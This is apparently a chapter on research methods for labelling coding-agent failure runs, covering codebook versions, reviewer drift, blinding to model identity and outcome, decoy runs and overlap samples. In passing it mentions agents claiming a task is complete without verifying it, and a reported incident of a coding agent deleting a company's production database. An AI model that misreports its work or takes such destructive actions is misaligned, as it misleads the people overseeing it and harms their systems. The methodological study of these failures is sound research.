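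For categories present in at least 85% of projects, Díaz and colleagues accepted 90% raw agreement instead of a kappa of 0.60, because kappa can be low when almost every item has the same label. They state that they set the 0.60 threshold in advance, but they describe this exception only alongside the results. The exception did not cover categories that were nearly always absent, where kappa can be low for the same reason. In the first round, reviewers agreed on 90% of projects about whether the agent must stop and ask a human, but the category failed because this content was absent about 88% of the time and so did not qualify for the exception.

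All eight categories passed the second round, one of them narrowly. The reviewers disagreed about requirements for changes in three of the 30 projects, and a fourth disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.5 or less. The researchers had corrected five transcription errors before calculating the final figures, as their rules allowed. When a result is this close, someone who can't see the effect on kappa should decide which errors to correct.

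Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. Suppose a category applies to half of all items and its long-run kappa is 0.50. In a test of 30 items, it would still reach a pass mark of 0.60 about a third of the time, and in two attempts it would more likely than not pass at least once. Pilot results can help a team decide when to stop revising, but the agreement it publishes should come from runs labelled after the freeze.

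### Freezing a version and correcting it later

Fei and colleagues froze their list of patterns at saturation, but saturation doesn't show that reviewers apply the list consistently. After the invented team's second pilot, eight disagreements remain, and no pair of labels accounts for more than two of them. No single rule seems to be at fault, so the team freezes version 1.1.

Serious problems can still emerge after the codebook is frozen. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) scored 134 interactive systems from 0 to 2 on seven qualities that support reflection. A second reviewer scored the same systems using the frozen version 1.0 of the codebook, without seeing Akhtar's scores. Agreement was lowest on whether a system protects users' idle moments, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like kappa) of 0.32.

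The two reviewers disagreed on this quality for 72 systems. For 44 of them, Akhtar had given a 0 and the second reviewer a 1. The codebook reserved 0 for systems that fill idle time or demand attention, for instance with notifications. Akhtar, who wrote that rule, had also given a 0 to systems that only left idle time unprotected, so the second reviewer had followed the rule more closely.

Missing information probably did not cause the disagreement. The second reviewer had read the full paper for 85 of the systems, and agreement on this quality was 36% for those and 63% for the rest. The two groups contain different systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

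Akhtar wrote general rules to resolve four recurring disagreements, without looking at the scores of individual systems, and issued version 1.1 of the codebook. Akhtar then settled the remaining 309 disagreements one by one. The published reliability figures come from the first round. The second reviewer later rescored 49 systems from the full papers using version 1.1, and alpha for idle moments was 0.67. Akhtar doesn't count this as a second reliability test, because the reviewer had already seen both sets of scores for the disputed items.

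Keeping the first-round figures avoids inflation, but they describe version 1.0, while the final scores follow version 1.1. Testing the new version on systems that neither person had scored would have provided figures for version 1.1. Teams that study coding agents can usually do this more easily, since they have unread runs or can produce more.

### Drift during long labelling

Reviewers can *drift*, gradually changing how they apply a codebook even when its wording stays the same. For example, someone who has just seen 50 unverified completions may start to expect them. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), the researchers found no reason to change their codebook in 18 blocks of new data. But while writing the article, they noticed that they had used one family of labels too often and went back to apply it more strictly.

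The easiest way to protect against drift is to label runs in random order. If a reviewer labels all of agent A's runs first and agent C's last, drift will look like a difference between the agents. Random order spreads the drift across all the agents. It also makes drift easier to detect, because without it each label should be about equally common early and late. In the invented sample, reviewers label 35% of the 300 runs as unverified completion. Chance alone would rarely make that rate differ by more than 13 percentage points between the first 100 runs and the last 100.

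Hidden repeats are a more direct check. Near the end, the team gives a reviewer 30 of the earliest runs again, renumbered and mixed in with new runs. Suppose the reviewer changes six of the 30 labels. If the changes go in different directions, they are probably ordinary inconsistency. If all six go from "incomplete change" to "unverified completion", the reviewer's standard has probably shifted. Six random changes between those two labels would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The team should avoid repeating memorable runs, which the reviewer may recognise.

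If the check reveals drift, the reviewer should reread the two entries and relabel every run with either label, without seeing the earlier choices. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of posts by people who wanted to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model, used a more limited check. After labelling all the posts, the researchers searched for ones they might have missed in the error-prone categories and reassessed them under the unchanged codebook. Looking only for missed cases tends to make a category larger, so a team should also recheck the cases already in it.

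Changing a rule partway through takes more work, because it can affect runs that nobody has questioned. Suppose the invented team finds after 200 runs that its definition of an ordinary check is still unclear. It has to revisit every run in which the agent declared the task done without running its changed code, whatever its current label, because relabelling only the runs that exposed the problem would leave the others under the old rule. Revisiting them is much easier if reviewers have recorded their answer to each step of the labelling procedure and the codebook version they used. If the team can't relabel all these runs, it should keep the frozen rule and report the problem.

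In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, two new reviewers independently relabelled all 981 listings with the revised codebook, replacing the first round of labels. If a new label differed from the old one, the listing went to a third person, who saw both new answers but not the old label. Agreement rose on 12 of the 13 features and held steady on the other. The reviewers had changed along with the codebook, so the clearer wording may explain only part of the improvement.

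## Hiding model identity and outcome from reviewers

Even with a frozen codebook, reviewers must use judgement on some runs, and they may be more lenient with a model they admire. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example know agent A's good reputation and therefore label five of its borderline runs "incomplete change" instead of "unverified completion". Agent A's share of unverified completions falls from 20% to 15%. Each of its sampled runs has a weight of 12, so the estimate for all failed runs falls from 27.5% to 24.5%. Reading more runs would not correct this, because the same reviewers would bring the same bias to the extra runs.

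*Blinding* guards against such errors by withholding information that could sway a reviewer.

| Information | How it could sway a reviewer | How well a team can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI wrote the patch | People may hold AI code to a different standard | Fairly well for a patch, but a trajectory gives it away |
| Which model produced the run | The model's reputation fills in for missing evidence | Partly, because its style remains |
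| The experimental condition, such as extra instructions for the agent | Reviewers may expect the instructions to help | Well, unless the agent mentions them |
| The test outcome | A reviewer who knows that a run failed will look until a mistake turns up | Usually only for a first reading |
| The team's hypothesis | Reviewers may settle doubtful cases in the expected direction | Only with reviewers from outside the team |

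*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) uses a language model to check evidence from machine-learning studies for defects. The researchers first remove the experimental condition, the model's name and the name of whoever ran the study. The prompt also tells the reviewer not to speculate about these details, which may discourage guessing but can't stop a reviewer from recognising a familiar style.

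The hypothesis is hardest to hide from researchers who label their own runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a file of rules changes how coding agents behave. Dhuri wrote the hypotheses and labelled every item alone, so the labelling could be blind only to the agent, task and condition behind each item.

Reviewers also shouldn't see each other's labels or any automatic ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which the requested features change over time, the first author checked a model's labels by labelling a sample without seeing them.

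### When reviewers need the outcome

Hiding the test result makes some reviews impossible. *CodeTracer*'s reviewers trace each failure backward from the failing test, and the first step in the invented codebook is to compare every failed test with the task text. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used test results to attribute each of 263 failed runs to the earliest mistake that explained the outcome.

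*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* gives an idea of how often reviewers miss mistakes when they don't know a run's outcome. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software-engineering background each read 30 failed runs without knowing how they had ended. The person found no mistake in seven of them, and the model found none in 11.

Knowing whether a run passed can also bias how a reviewer judges the agent's decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. People gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though the decision-maker had the same information in both versions. A reviewer may likewise consider an agent's checks careless if they know the run failed, but reasonable if they know it passed.

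Two-stage reading is a compromise in which the reviewer first reads without the sensitive information and saves an answer, then sees the rest and may revise it. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes the use of this method at ITCS 2023, a computer science conference. Reviewers there learned who had written a paper only after submitting their first review, and could then change that review.

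Feng and colleagues used two stages to judge whether an agent could have foreseen a user's next request. The reviewer first read only what the agent knew at that point and wrote down up to three likely requests. The reviewer then saw the real request and assigned the labels. A reviewer who saw the real request first could easily have thought it obvious.

In the first stage, the hypothetical team gives its reviewers the task text, trajectory and patch. The reviewers record the evidence that the codebook requires for "unverified completion", including the result of an ordinary check on the patch, and save their answers. In the second stage, they open the test output, follow the codebook's five steps and choose the label.

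The ordinary check belongs in the first stage because it is meant to show what the agent could have found without the hidden tests. In the Django run, a reviewer who has read the failing test knows to try a Unicode username and would blame the missing check. A reviewer who hasn't read it might try only a name in plain English letters, see the program reject it, conclude that a check would have found nothing, and blame the overlooked pattern instead. If reviewers later change a first-stage answer, the team keeps both versions and reports how often answers changed.

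### How agents give themselves away

Some clues to an agent's identity are explicit. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies agents by account names, links to the agent's website, and credit lines, such as Claude Code's listing of Claude as a co-author. A team can use the same list to decide what to remove. A few comments in the study matched several agents, usually because one agent had quoted another, so a packet should omit the names of all agents, whichever one produced the run.

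Removing names also leaves most stylistic clues in place. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 33,580 pull requests to identify which of five coding agents wrote each one. It used 41 features, such as message length and the number of files changed, and reached an F1 score of 97.2%. This score combines how often the classifier's guesses are right with how many of each agent's pull requests it finds. OpenAI's Codex tended to write multi-line commit messages, the notes that accompany a saved change. Cursor's descriptions contained many bullet points and links, and Claude Code wrote many comments and conditional statements.

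Some agents are harder to recognise than the 97.2% average suggests. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so its near-perfect results dominate the average. The classifier identified only 57% of the pull requests by Claude Code, which had the fewest.

A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), tested how much this identification depends on explicit markers. Removing credit lines, links, templates and product names lowered the F1 score by only 0.026. The descriptions and commit messages carried nearly all the information about the agent, and the code added very little.

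Studies of complete programs suggest that code can also reveal which model wrote it. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an earlier result in which classifiers were 94.5% accurate at telling apart C programs written by five models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that deleting the comments from code reduced the accuracy of four classifiers by only 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points.

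The difference probably arises because a model that writes a whole program can choose its own structure, whereas an agent that changes a few lines has to fit into an existing project. *AgenTag* also used at most the first 4,000 characters of added code, and its classifiers might have found more with the rest. A team that reviews small repairs should therefore worry most about the agent's messages. If its agents write whole programs, the code itself is likely to reveal which model wrote it.

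Trajectories contain further clues that these studies didn't examine. In *FeatureArc*, nine agents ran in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and its records kept Codex's own format for tool calls. Anyone who read the raw records could identify GPT-6 Astra from that format.

### Preparing the packets

Somebody who will not label any runs should prepare a packet for each one. In the invented example, this person proceeds as follows:

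1. Give each packet a random key, such as R-4821, in place of the agent's name and run number.
2. Save the list that connects keys to runs where the reviewers can't open it, and record a hash of the file. If anyone edits the list later, its hash will no longer match.
3. Convert all trajectories to one layout, and put the test output in a separate file for the second stage.
4. Replace the names of models, agents and companies with neutral words. Remove account names, credit lines, links to sessions and anything else that serves only to identify the tool.
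5. Look for files that give the agent away, such as an instruction file named after a product, and rename them throughout the packet.
6. Add decoys and shuffle all the packets together.
7. Ask somebody outside the team to guess the agent in 20 packets and explain each guess, then remove the clues that person used.
8. Open the list of keys only after the reviewers have saved their final labels.

Random keys matter because sequential numbers can reveal which agent produced a run. If the preparer numbered agent A's runs from 1 to 100, a reviewer who recognised one of them could identify the rest. The shuffle should also separate runs of the same task, because reviewers who see three attempts side by side can compare their styles.

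In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the two reviewers received plain, static pages that showed only the task and the agent's steps, in random order. Such pages also have no links to the original run.

### What redaction costs

Reviewers often need the text that most clearly identifies the agent. For instance, they can't apply the code "unverified completion" without reading the agent's closing message. The preparer can replace names in that message but can't change the rest of the wording, so some of the agent's style will remain.

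How much to redact depends on what reviewers need to judge. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models judged 90 patches to Django at three settings for how much work a model does before answering. The models saw each patch as a single anonymous change, without the agent's messages. This works well for judging whether a patch is correct, but reviewers could not tell from such material whether the agent had checked its work or misreported it.

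Automatic replacement also removes ordinary words that match product names. *AgenTag* deletes "cursor", for example, even when it means a position in a database. Ghaleb accepted this because it gives a more cautious estimate of how recognisable the agents are. In a review of failures, the same rule could make a bug report about a database cursor incomprehensible. The preparer should therefore check each replacement of an ordinary word, or at least those in the task text and the patch.

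Leftover files pose a similar problem. When METR asked maintainers to judge patches, it removed debugging files the agents had left behind, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. For the first few patches, it had left the files in and asked maintainers to ignore them. But in a review of failures, a leftover file may be the reason a run failed, for example if the project's tests pick it up and crash. The preparer can give such a file a neutral name but shouldn't delete it.

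Converting trajectories to one layout can hide malformed tool calls, which may be the decisive error. The preparer should keep the tool's error message word for word and store the original record. If a reviewer needs the original to decide on a label, the preparer can show the relevant passage and note that the item is no longer blind. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) recommended a similar emergency option after hiding authors' names from code reviewers at Google.

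### Recording items that reveal themselves

Some packets will reveal what they should hide, even with careful preparation. In Feng and colleagues' study, coding agents labelled three batches of 49 items, and one of the authors then reviewed them. Labelling had two stages, with the first answer due before the agent saw a later request. In the first batch, both stages were in one packet, with only an instruction to read them in order. In the second, an indexing error put the later request into nine of the first-stage packets. Feng and colleagues corrected the program that made the packets, checked all 49, and gave the nine to a new annotator who had not seen the requests. In the third batch, the stages had separate packets, and the program saved the first answer before it revealed the request.

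Using a fresh annotator was essential because someone who has seen the answer can no longer review blind. A human team therefore needs a reserve reviewer who doesn't see the material unless a packet reveals the answer to the original reviewer. Keeping the answer in a separate file is also much safer than telling reviewers what order to read in, since they could see it early by scrolling too far.

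Dhuri's study shows that blinding can fail more often in one experimental condition than in another. Dhuri replaced the agent, task and condition with random keys and labelled 687 messages before looking up what the keys stood for. Dhuri marked 21 messages as not blind because they mentioned the rules file. Seventeen came from agents that had received the real rules, which was the condition under test, and four from agents that had received a neutral file of similar length.

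Leaving out the 21 messages would have removed more evidence from one condition than from the others, so a team facing this problem should keep such items and report the results with and without them. A search for names can also miss leaks. Three further messages referred to the repository's "rules" or "instructions" without naming the file, and Dhuri describes these as "blind in name only".

The labelling also stopped being blind before it was finished. In the first pass, Dhuri reviewed only the features that an automatic search had flagged, and discovered that the search had missed many only after opening the list of keys. Dhuri then confirmed 68 of 70 candidates in a second pass and 12 of 16 in a third, and also reread two labels confirmed earlier and overturned both. The paper discloses all this, but readers can't know whether a blind reviewer would have made the same decisions. Dhuri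 was the only reviewer, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured either. The team should check its lists for gaps before opening the keys.

Expanding a study after seeing its results can also compromise blinding. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026), a model judged pairs of answers with the names of the two methods masked. The researchers added more pairs after seeing earlier results, so they don't call the larger comparison fully blind. They also warn that an answer's wording can reveal which method produced it.

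### Decoys

A reviewer who knows that every run in the sample failed is not blind to the outcome, even if the test output is hidden. The team can make reviewers less certain of the outcome by mixing in *decoys*, such as successful runs that look the same.

The two reviewers in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* read 30 failed runs mixed with ten successful ones that served as decoys. One reviewer marked a mistake in one decoy, and the other in none. Four other language models reported mistakes in more of the same decoys: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in eight each, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three.

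The two GPT-6 models each reported a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but they also reported mistakes in most of the successful runs used as decoys. Without the decoys, they would have seemed the most thorough reviewers. Some of the mistakes reported in successful runs may be real, since an agent can make an error, repair it and pass. Even so, a reviewer who reports a mistake in almost every run provides little evidence about why a particular run failed.

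With only ten decoys, a reviewer who marks one of them could still have a long-run false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Avoiding false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the labels on failed runs are right. The researchers took ten steps that the human reviewer had labelled as mistakes and restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each one. For five of the ten, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

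The more decoys there are, the less safely reviewers can assume that a run failed. If the invented team adds 30 successes to its 300 failures, a reviewer who assumes that every run failed will be right 91% of the time. That falls to 75% with 100 successes and 50% with 300. Barke and colleagues' reviewers needed at least 20 minutes per run, so 100 decoys would take more than 33 hours at that pace. Decoys add less work if the team wanted to sample successful runs anyway. Reviewers need a "no mistake found" option in the first stage, and the team leaves the decoys out when it estimates how common each failure mode is.

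Shen and colleagues' three model reviewers had rejected correct patches in 27 reviews. Two of the same models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged whether the complaint in each review was real. The researchers mixed in 27 reviews that had rejected a patch for good reason, because a model that could detect that every review was a false alarm might have dismissed every complaint.

The models accepted the complaint as a real defect in what the task required for 24 of the 27 decoys, but for only one of the 27 false alarms. Most of the other false alarms described a real defect that the official repair shared, so the reviewer was right about the defect but had rejected a patch as good as the official one. In five of the 24 accepted decoys, an earlier step had recorded the review as naming something other than the known defect. A count of reviews that name the known defect therefore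 understates how often the reviewers had a good reason.

### Human patches as a baseline

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 written by humans, all for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, without being told who or what had written it. They knew that some patches came from humans and that the patches had passed automated tests. METR disclosed the test result because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks on old versions of the code.

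The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. If METR had shown them only AI patches, readers might have blamed every rejection on the AI. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests.

The maintainers lacked some of their usual tools, and opinions about style differ, so the 68% doesn't mean that a third of the accepted patches were bad. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. With only 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%. Across that range, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

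METR also checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same problem again. The maintainers reviewed patches in waves, with at most one patch per problem in each wave. The acceptance rate rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no sign of a trend, though a small one could exist.

METR doesn't claim that the maintainers were unable to guess the source. The human patches were already in the projects, so a maintainer might remember them, and AI code can have recognisable patterns. Redaction can't remove what a reviewer remembers, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. In Shen and colleagues' study, the reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 that seemed to rely on memory of the official repair accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for its other reviews. Harder patches might explain both the reliance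 on memory and the mistakes, but a model that remembers the official repair may well accept a wrong patch because it resembles that repair.

### Testing whether reviewers can guess

The simplest way to test blinding is to ask reviewers which model they think produced each item. Shen and colleagues tried this with the two models that classified the 232 reviews rejecting a patch. Three Claude models had written the reviews in nearly equal numbers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed correctly for 69 reviews (30%), no better than chance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to guess for any of them.

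This suggests that the blinding worked for Claude Opus 5.5. The refusals aren't evidence either way, because a reviewer can have a suspicion without stating it. The test was also relatively easy to pass, because the reviews were much shorter than agent trajectories and all three models that wrote them belonged to one family. People who have used three companies' agents for months could be considerably better at identifying them from full trajectories.

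Most evidence about human reviewers comes from their reviews of other people's work. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) covers three software conferences where reviewers could guess who had written a paper. Their guesses were right 72% to 85% of the time, but they guessed so seldom that 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often but no more accurately. Most reviewers at ITCS 2023 likewise reported not knowing the authors and being unable to guess them.

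Reviewers can guess a hidden identity more easily when there are few candidates. In a trial at Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues hid the author's name in 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers, and the engineers could often tell which colleague had written the code. A reviewer of coding agents has even fewer candidates to consider, perhaps only three models.

The invented team waits until the reviewer has saved the final label, then asks them to guess which agent produced the run, rate their confidence and describe the clue behind the guess. Asking earlier would encourage reviewers to think about the agent while they judge the run. With 100 runs from each of three agents, random guessing would get about 100 of the 300 right, and usually between 84 and 116. If the reviewer gets 135 right, the blinding has partly failed, and the team should publish that figure and describe the clues.

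Reviewers may guess the agent correctly even when their labels are unbiased, because the agent's behaviour may identify it. If agent C often skips its checks, a reviewer may notice the skipped check, label the run correctly and then guess agent C. Labels can also be biased when reviewers guess poorly, since a reviewer who confidently mistakes agent C's runs for agent A's will still judge them by agent A's reputation.

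### Does blinding change the results?

Some experiments have shown that names influence reviewers. At the tenth WSDM conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins and colleagues had the same papers reviewed by people who could see the authors' names and people who could not. Those who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at top companies and universities. Reviewers who see a model's name could favor a well-known AI company in the same way, but these studies did not compare reviews of the same agent runs with and without the model's name.

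Medical researchers have studied the effects of blinding most closely, with conflicting results. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome in 21 trials. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. The two groups agreed about most patients, and the bias came from differing judgements on only a few. High agreement between reviewers therefore doesn't rule out an important bias.

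By contrast, the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (2020), found no average difference in estimated effects between blinded and unblinded trials, whether patients, carers or assessors had been blinded. Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials within 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials in all. They still advised researchers to keep blinding as a safeguard until others had repeated the work.

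Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded judgements of the same patients in 21 trials, so only the assessor and the blinding differed. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which also differ in their patients and methods, and those differences could hide a bias or cancel it out. But researchers may be more likely to arrange both kinds of assessment when they already expect bias, so the 21 trials may not be typical. Labelling agent runs resembles those 21 trials more closely, because it depends on judgement and a few borderline cases can change the result.

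A team can run its own comparison by having other reviewers label some of the same runs with the agents' names visible. Suppose they relabel 150 of the invented runs, and the blinded and unblinded reviewers disagree about "unverified completion" in 30 of them. The difference between the two groups' overall shares would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A sample of this size could reveal a strong bias, but not leniency as slight as that which shifted five of agent A's runs. The team should compare the groups separately for each agent, because leniency towards one agent and severity towards another could cancel out in the overall share.

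## Organising the second reviewer and settling disagreements

Blinding doesn't help if a reviewer misreads a rule or has an unusual idea of what counts as a check. The team can notice these problems only if a second reviewer labels some of the same runs. In the invented example, one reviewer labels all 300 runs and a second labels 100 of them.

### Choosing the second reviewer

The second reviewer can be someone who helped write the codebook, a trained outsider or an expert on the software. This choice affects what the team can conclude when the two reviewers agree.

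Two authors may agree partly because they share an understanding they never wrote down, as MAST's experts may have done. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's production database, into 12 failure modes. Two of the authors developed the modes from 200 incidents, which they relabelled after each of more than sixteen revisions. They then independently labelled 139 incidents, 20% of the total, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes. Someone who had only the codebook might have agreed with them less. Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't mention excluding the original 200 incidents from this test. If they drew the 139 at random from all 695, the two authors would already have labelled roughly 40 of them.

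An outsider who works from the codebook alone tests whether the written rules are enough. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* argues that agreement statistics are inappropriate if a team wants to know only whether its own members are consistent, because they risk "creating the illusion of rigor". That goes too far for a review of runs, because when two members divide the labelling, the team needs to know whether it can combine their results. But it shouldn't present their agreement as evidence that other teams could use the codebook.

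An expert, such as a maintainer of the software, can better judge whether a label is right. For example, a Django maintainer might know that the username pattern appears in two places. However, an expert may disagree with the first reviewer because of that extra knowledge, so low agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that the codebook is unclear. Having an expert check some of the final labels separately is often more useful.

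A second person can also help explain why the first labels look wrong. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied language models' mistakes on mathematics problems in eleven languages. One category covered answers in which the model noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. A language model assigned the labels, and native speakers checked a sample. The speakers almost always agreed with the labelling model about whether an answer was correct, but their kappa for this category was only 0.093.

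To check whether the category was too vague to apply, Beesetty asked another native speaker of each language to label 142 of the same answers. The two sets of human labels had a kappa of 0.659, excluding 21 answers the new reviewers called unclear. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem lay with the original labelling. When the same language model received the instructions written for the people, its kappa with the new reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Small differences in instructions can evidently matter a great deal, so both reviewers need the same codebook version, examples and answer form.

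The invented team's second reviewer is a developer who took part in the pilots but didn't write the codebook. The agreement between the two reviewers will show how well the codebook works for people who have practised with it, but not for people who are new to it.

### Keeping the reviews independent

Two reviews are independent if neither reviewer sees the other's labels, notes or highlighted passages, and they don't discuss any runs until both have saved their answers. A shared draft, like the one in *Failure as a Process*, also makes the reviews less independent.

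When a reviewer asks about the rules, the person running the review should send the answer to both reviewers in the same words and keep a record of it. If a reviewer wants a new category, they should note the suggestion and use "other" for now. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, likewise treats new categories as suggestions for the next version of the instructions.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether its human reviewers had access to a language model's verdicts. The study covered 225 runs by agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding anomalies in a cooling unit's sensor data. The model and a human reviewer each looked for hallucinations, which here include skipped steps as well as invented facts. The paper describes the human review as "blind, without access to the LLM judge's output". But its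 description of the preparation says that the PDF for each run included the model's verdict, with the type and location of the hallucination. Reviewers were told to "initially ignore" the verdict and compare it with their own findings at the end.

If the second account is right, the reviewers were not blind to the model's verdict, and some probably saw it before they decided. They didn't simply copy it, since they found no hallucination in 36 runs that the model had flagged. But the verdict could have swayed them in doubtful cases and raised the reported kappa of 0.456. It should have been kept in a separate file, like the test output in a two-stage reading.

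The paper calls that kappa inter-annotator agreement, but it also compares people with the model, not with each other. The protocol assigns one person to each run. Badave and colleagues take the similar rates at which reviewers from two groups agreed with the model, 64.9% and 59.7%, as a sign of consistent standards. But two people can agree with a model equally often and still disagree with each other about many runs.

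### Labelling all the runs twice or only some

Some teams have two people label every run. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examines coding agents that divide a task among several helpers working at the same time. Three people shared the labelling of 1,062 runs. Two of them independently labelled each run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77.

In full double review, a second reviewer labels every run, so the team can find and settle every disagreement. At 20 minutes per run, a second review of all 300 runs in the invented example would take 100 hours. Reviewing only an *overlap sample* of 100 runs would take about 33 hours, but the other 200 would have only one person's label. In the second pilot, the reviewers disagreed on eight of 60 runs. At that rate, they would disagree on about 27 of those 200.

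The team can't identify those 27 runs, but the overlap may reveal a pattern. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) used a fixed rule to sort 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, and one author independently labelled a random 100 of them. With three broad categories, the author's labels matched the rule's on 90 runs (kappa 0.80). The author labelled the other ten "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the right code but still fails, while the rule put them in other categories. Despite the high agreement, the category's share of the sample was therefore ten percentage points larger by the author's labels. A team that finds such a one-sided pattern should also recheck the affected categories in the runs outside the overlap.

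#### Drawing the overlap

Somebody who labels no runs should draw the overlap at random within each stratum. In the invented example, this person draws 34 of agent A's sampled runs and 33 each from B and C. The first reviewer shouldn't know which runs these are, because people tend to take more care when they know somebody will check their work. The overlap shouldn't be the first 100 runs the reviewer finishes, because any later drift in the labelling would go unnoticed.

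The team also has to measure agreement on the judgements it will publish. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students labelled failed runs by agents that operate ordinary computer programs. A second student independently labelled 30% of the runs from three agents, stratified by type of task. The students recorded the step that caused each failure and the type of error, but the agreement table covers only whether the agent completed its task, with kappa between 0.77 and 0.88. Agreement on the cause could be lower, as it was in Tang and colleagues' study.

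#### How large the overlap should be

Many teams label a fixed share of their runs twice, often about 20%. But the precision of the agreement figure depends mainly on the number of runs. The 100 runs in *Coherence Collapse* were only 11% of the total, yet they provide more evidence than an 18% overlap of 60 runs in Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*

Bai and colleagues studied coding agents that repair security flaws. Automatic checks had flagged 331 patches that seemed to work but might still be vulnerable. One reviewer sorted all of them into clear vulnerabilities, partial repairs and false alarms, and a second reviewer independently sorted 60 of them.

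| First reviewer's label | Second: clear vulnerability | Second: partial repair | Second: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear vulnerability | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial repair | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| False alarm | 1 | 1 | 41 |

The reviewers agreed on 53 of the 60 patches, and kappa was 0.73. But 41 of those agreements were on false alarms, which the study then discarded. Counting partial repairs, 19 patches were judged still vulnerable by at least one reviewer, but only 13 by both. The second reviewer would have discarded four of the 17 patches the first wanted to keep. The first reviewer alone decided on the 271 patches outside the overlap.

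The same problem affects rare failure modes even when both reviewers label a larger sample. "Limited visibility", in which users can't tell what an agent is doing, applies to 38 of Wang, Zhu and colleagues' 695 incidents. A random 20% sample of the incidents would include about eight of these. The reported kappa of 0.85 for this mode would then correspond to about two disagreements between the reviewers, and two more would reduce it to roughly 0.7.

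ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of its text-analysis software, bases the size of the overlap on how common the categories are. With four equally common categories, the calculation uses a share of 25%. If some categories are more common than others, it uses a smaller share and requires a larger sample.

A team can roughly estimate how many runs both reviewers should label by dividing the number of examples it wants by the label's expected share of runs. To get about ten examples, it needs 29 runs for a label that applies to 35% of them, 100 for a 10% label, and 333 for a 3% label. The overlap in the invented example should contain about 35 unverified completions, which is enough for a useful check. Even the full sample of 300 is too small for the 3% label.

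The second reviewer can label extra runs to check a rare category. These runs should include every run the first reviewer gave that label, plus some from the categories most easily confused with it. If the second reviewer saw only runs with the rare label, they could find cases where the first reviewer had misapplied it, but not cases where the first reviewer had missed it. The team should mix the extra runs with ordinary ones. It should also leave them out of the main agreement figure, because it didn't choose them at random.

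### A test with two outside reviewers

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) offers a good model for organising a second review. Contamination means an AI system has had access to a test's answers or related information, which can inflate its score. The researchers tested whether outsiders could use their codebook to record what reports on AI tests disclose about contamination and test conditions. They publicly registered their plan before labelling began and have since completed the study, with a few departures from it.

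| Step | Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One outsider | Two outsiders, working only from a manual based on the frozen codebook |
| Pilot | Label nine documents, discuss them, amend the rules and relabel all nine | The researchers amended the rules, but nobody relabelled the nine |
| Consistency over time | Each reviewer relabels five documents without seeing the earlier answers | Only one reviewer did this |
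| Agreement | Calculate and save it before settling any dispute | As planned |
| Adjudication | An author who labels nothing settles disputes in random order, without seeing running totals | As planned, for 98 disputed answers |
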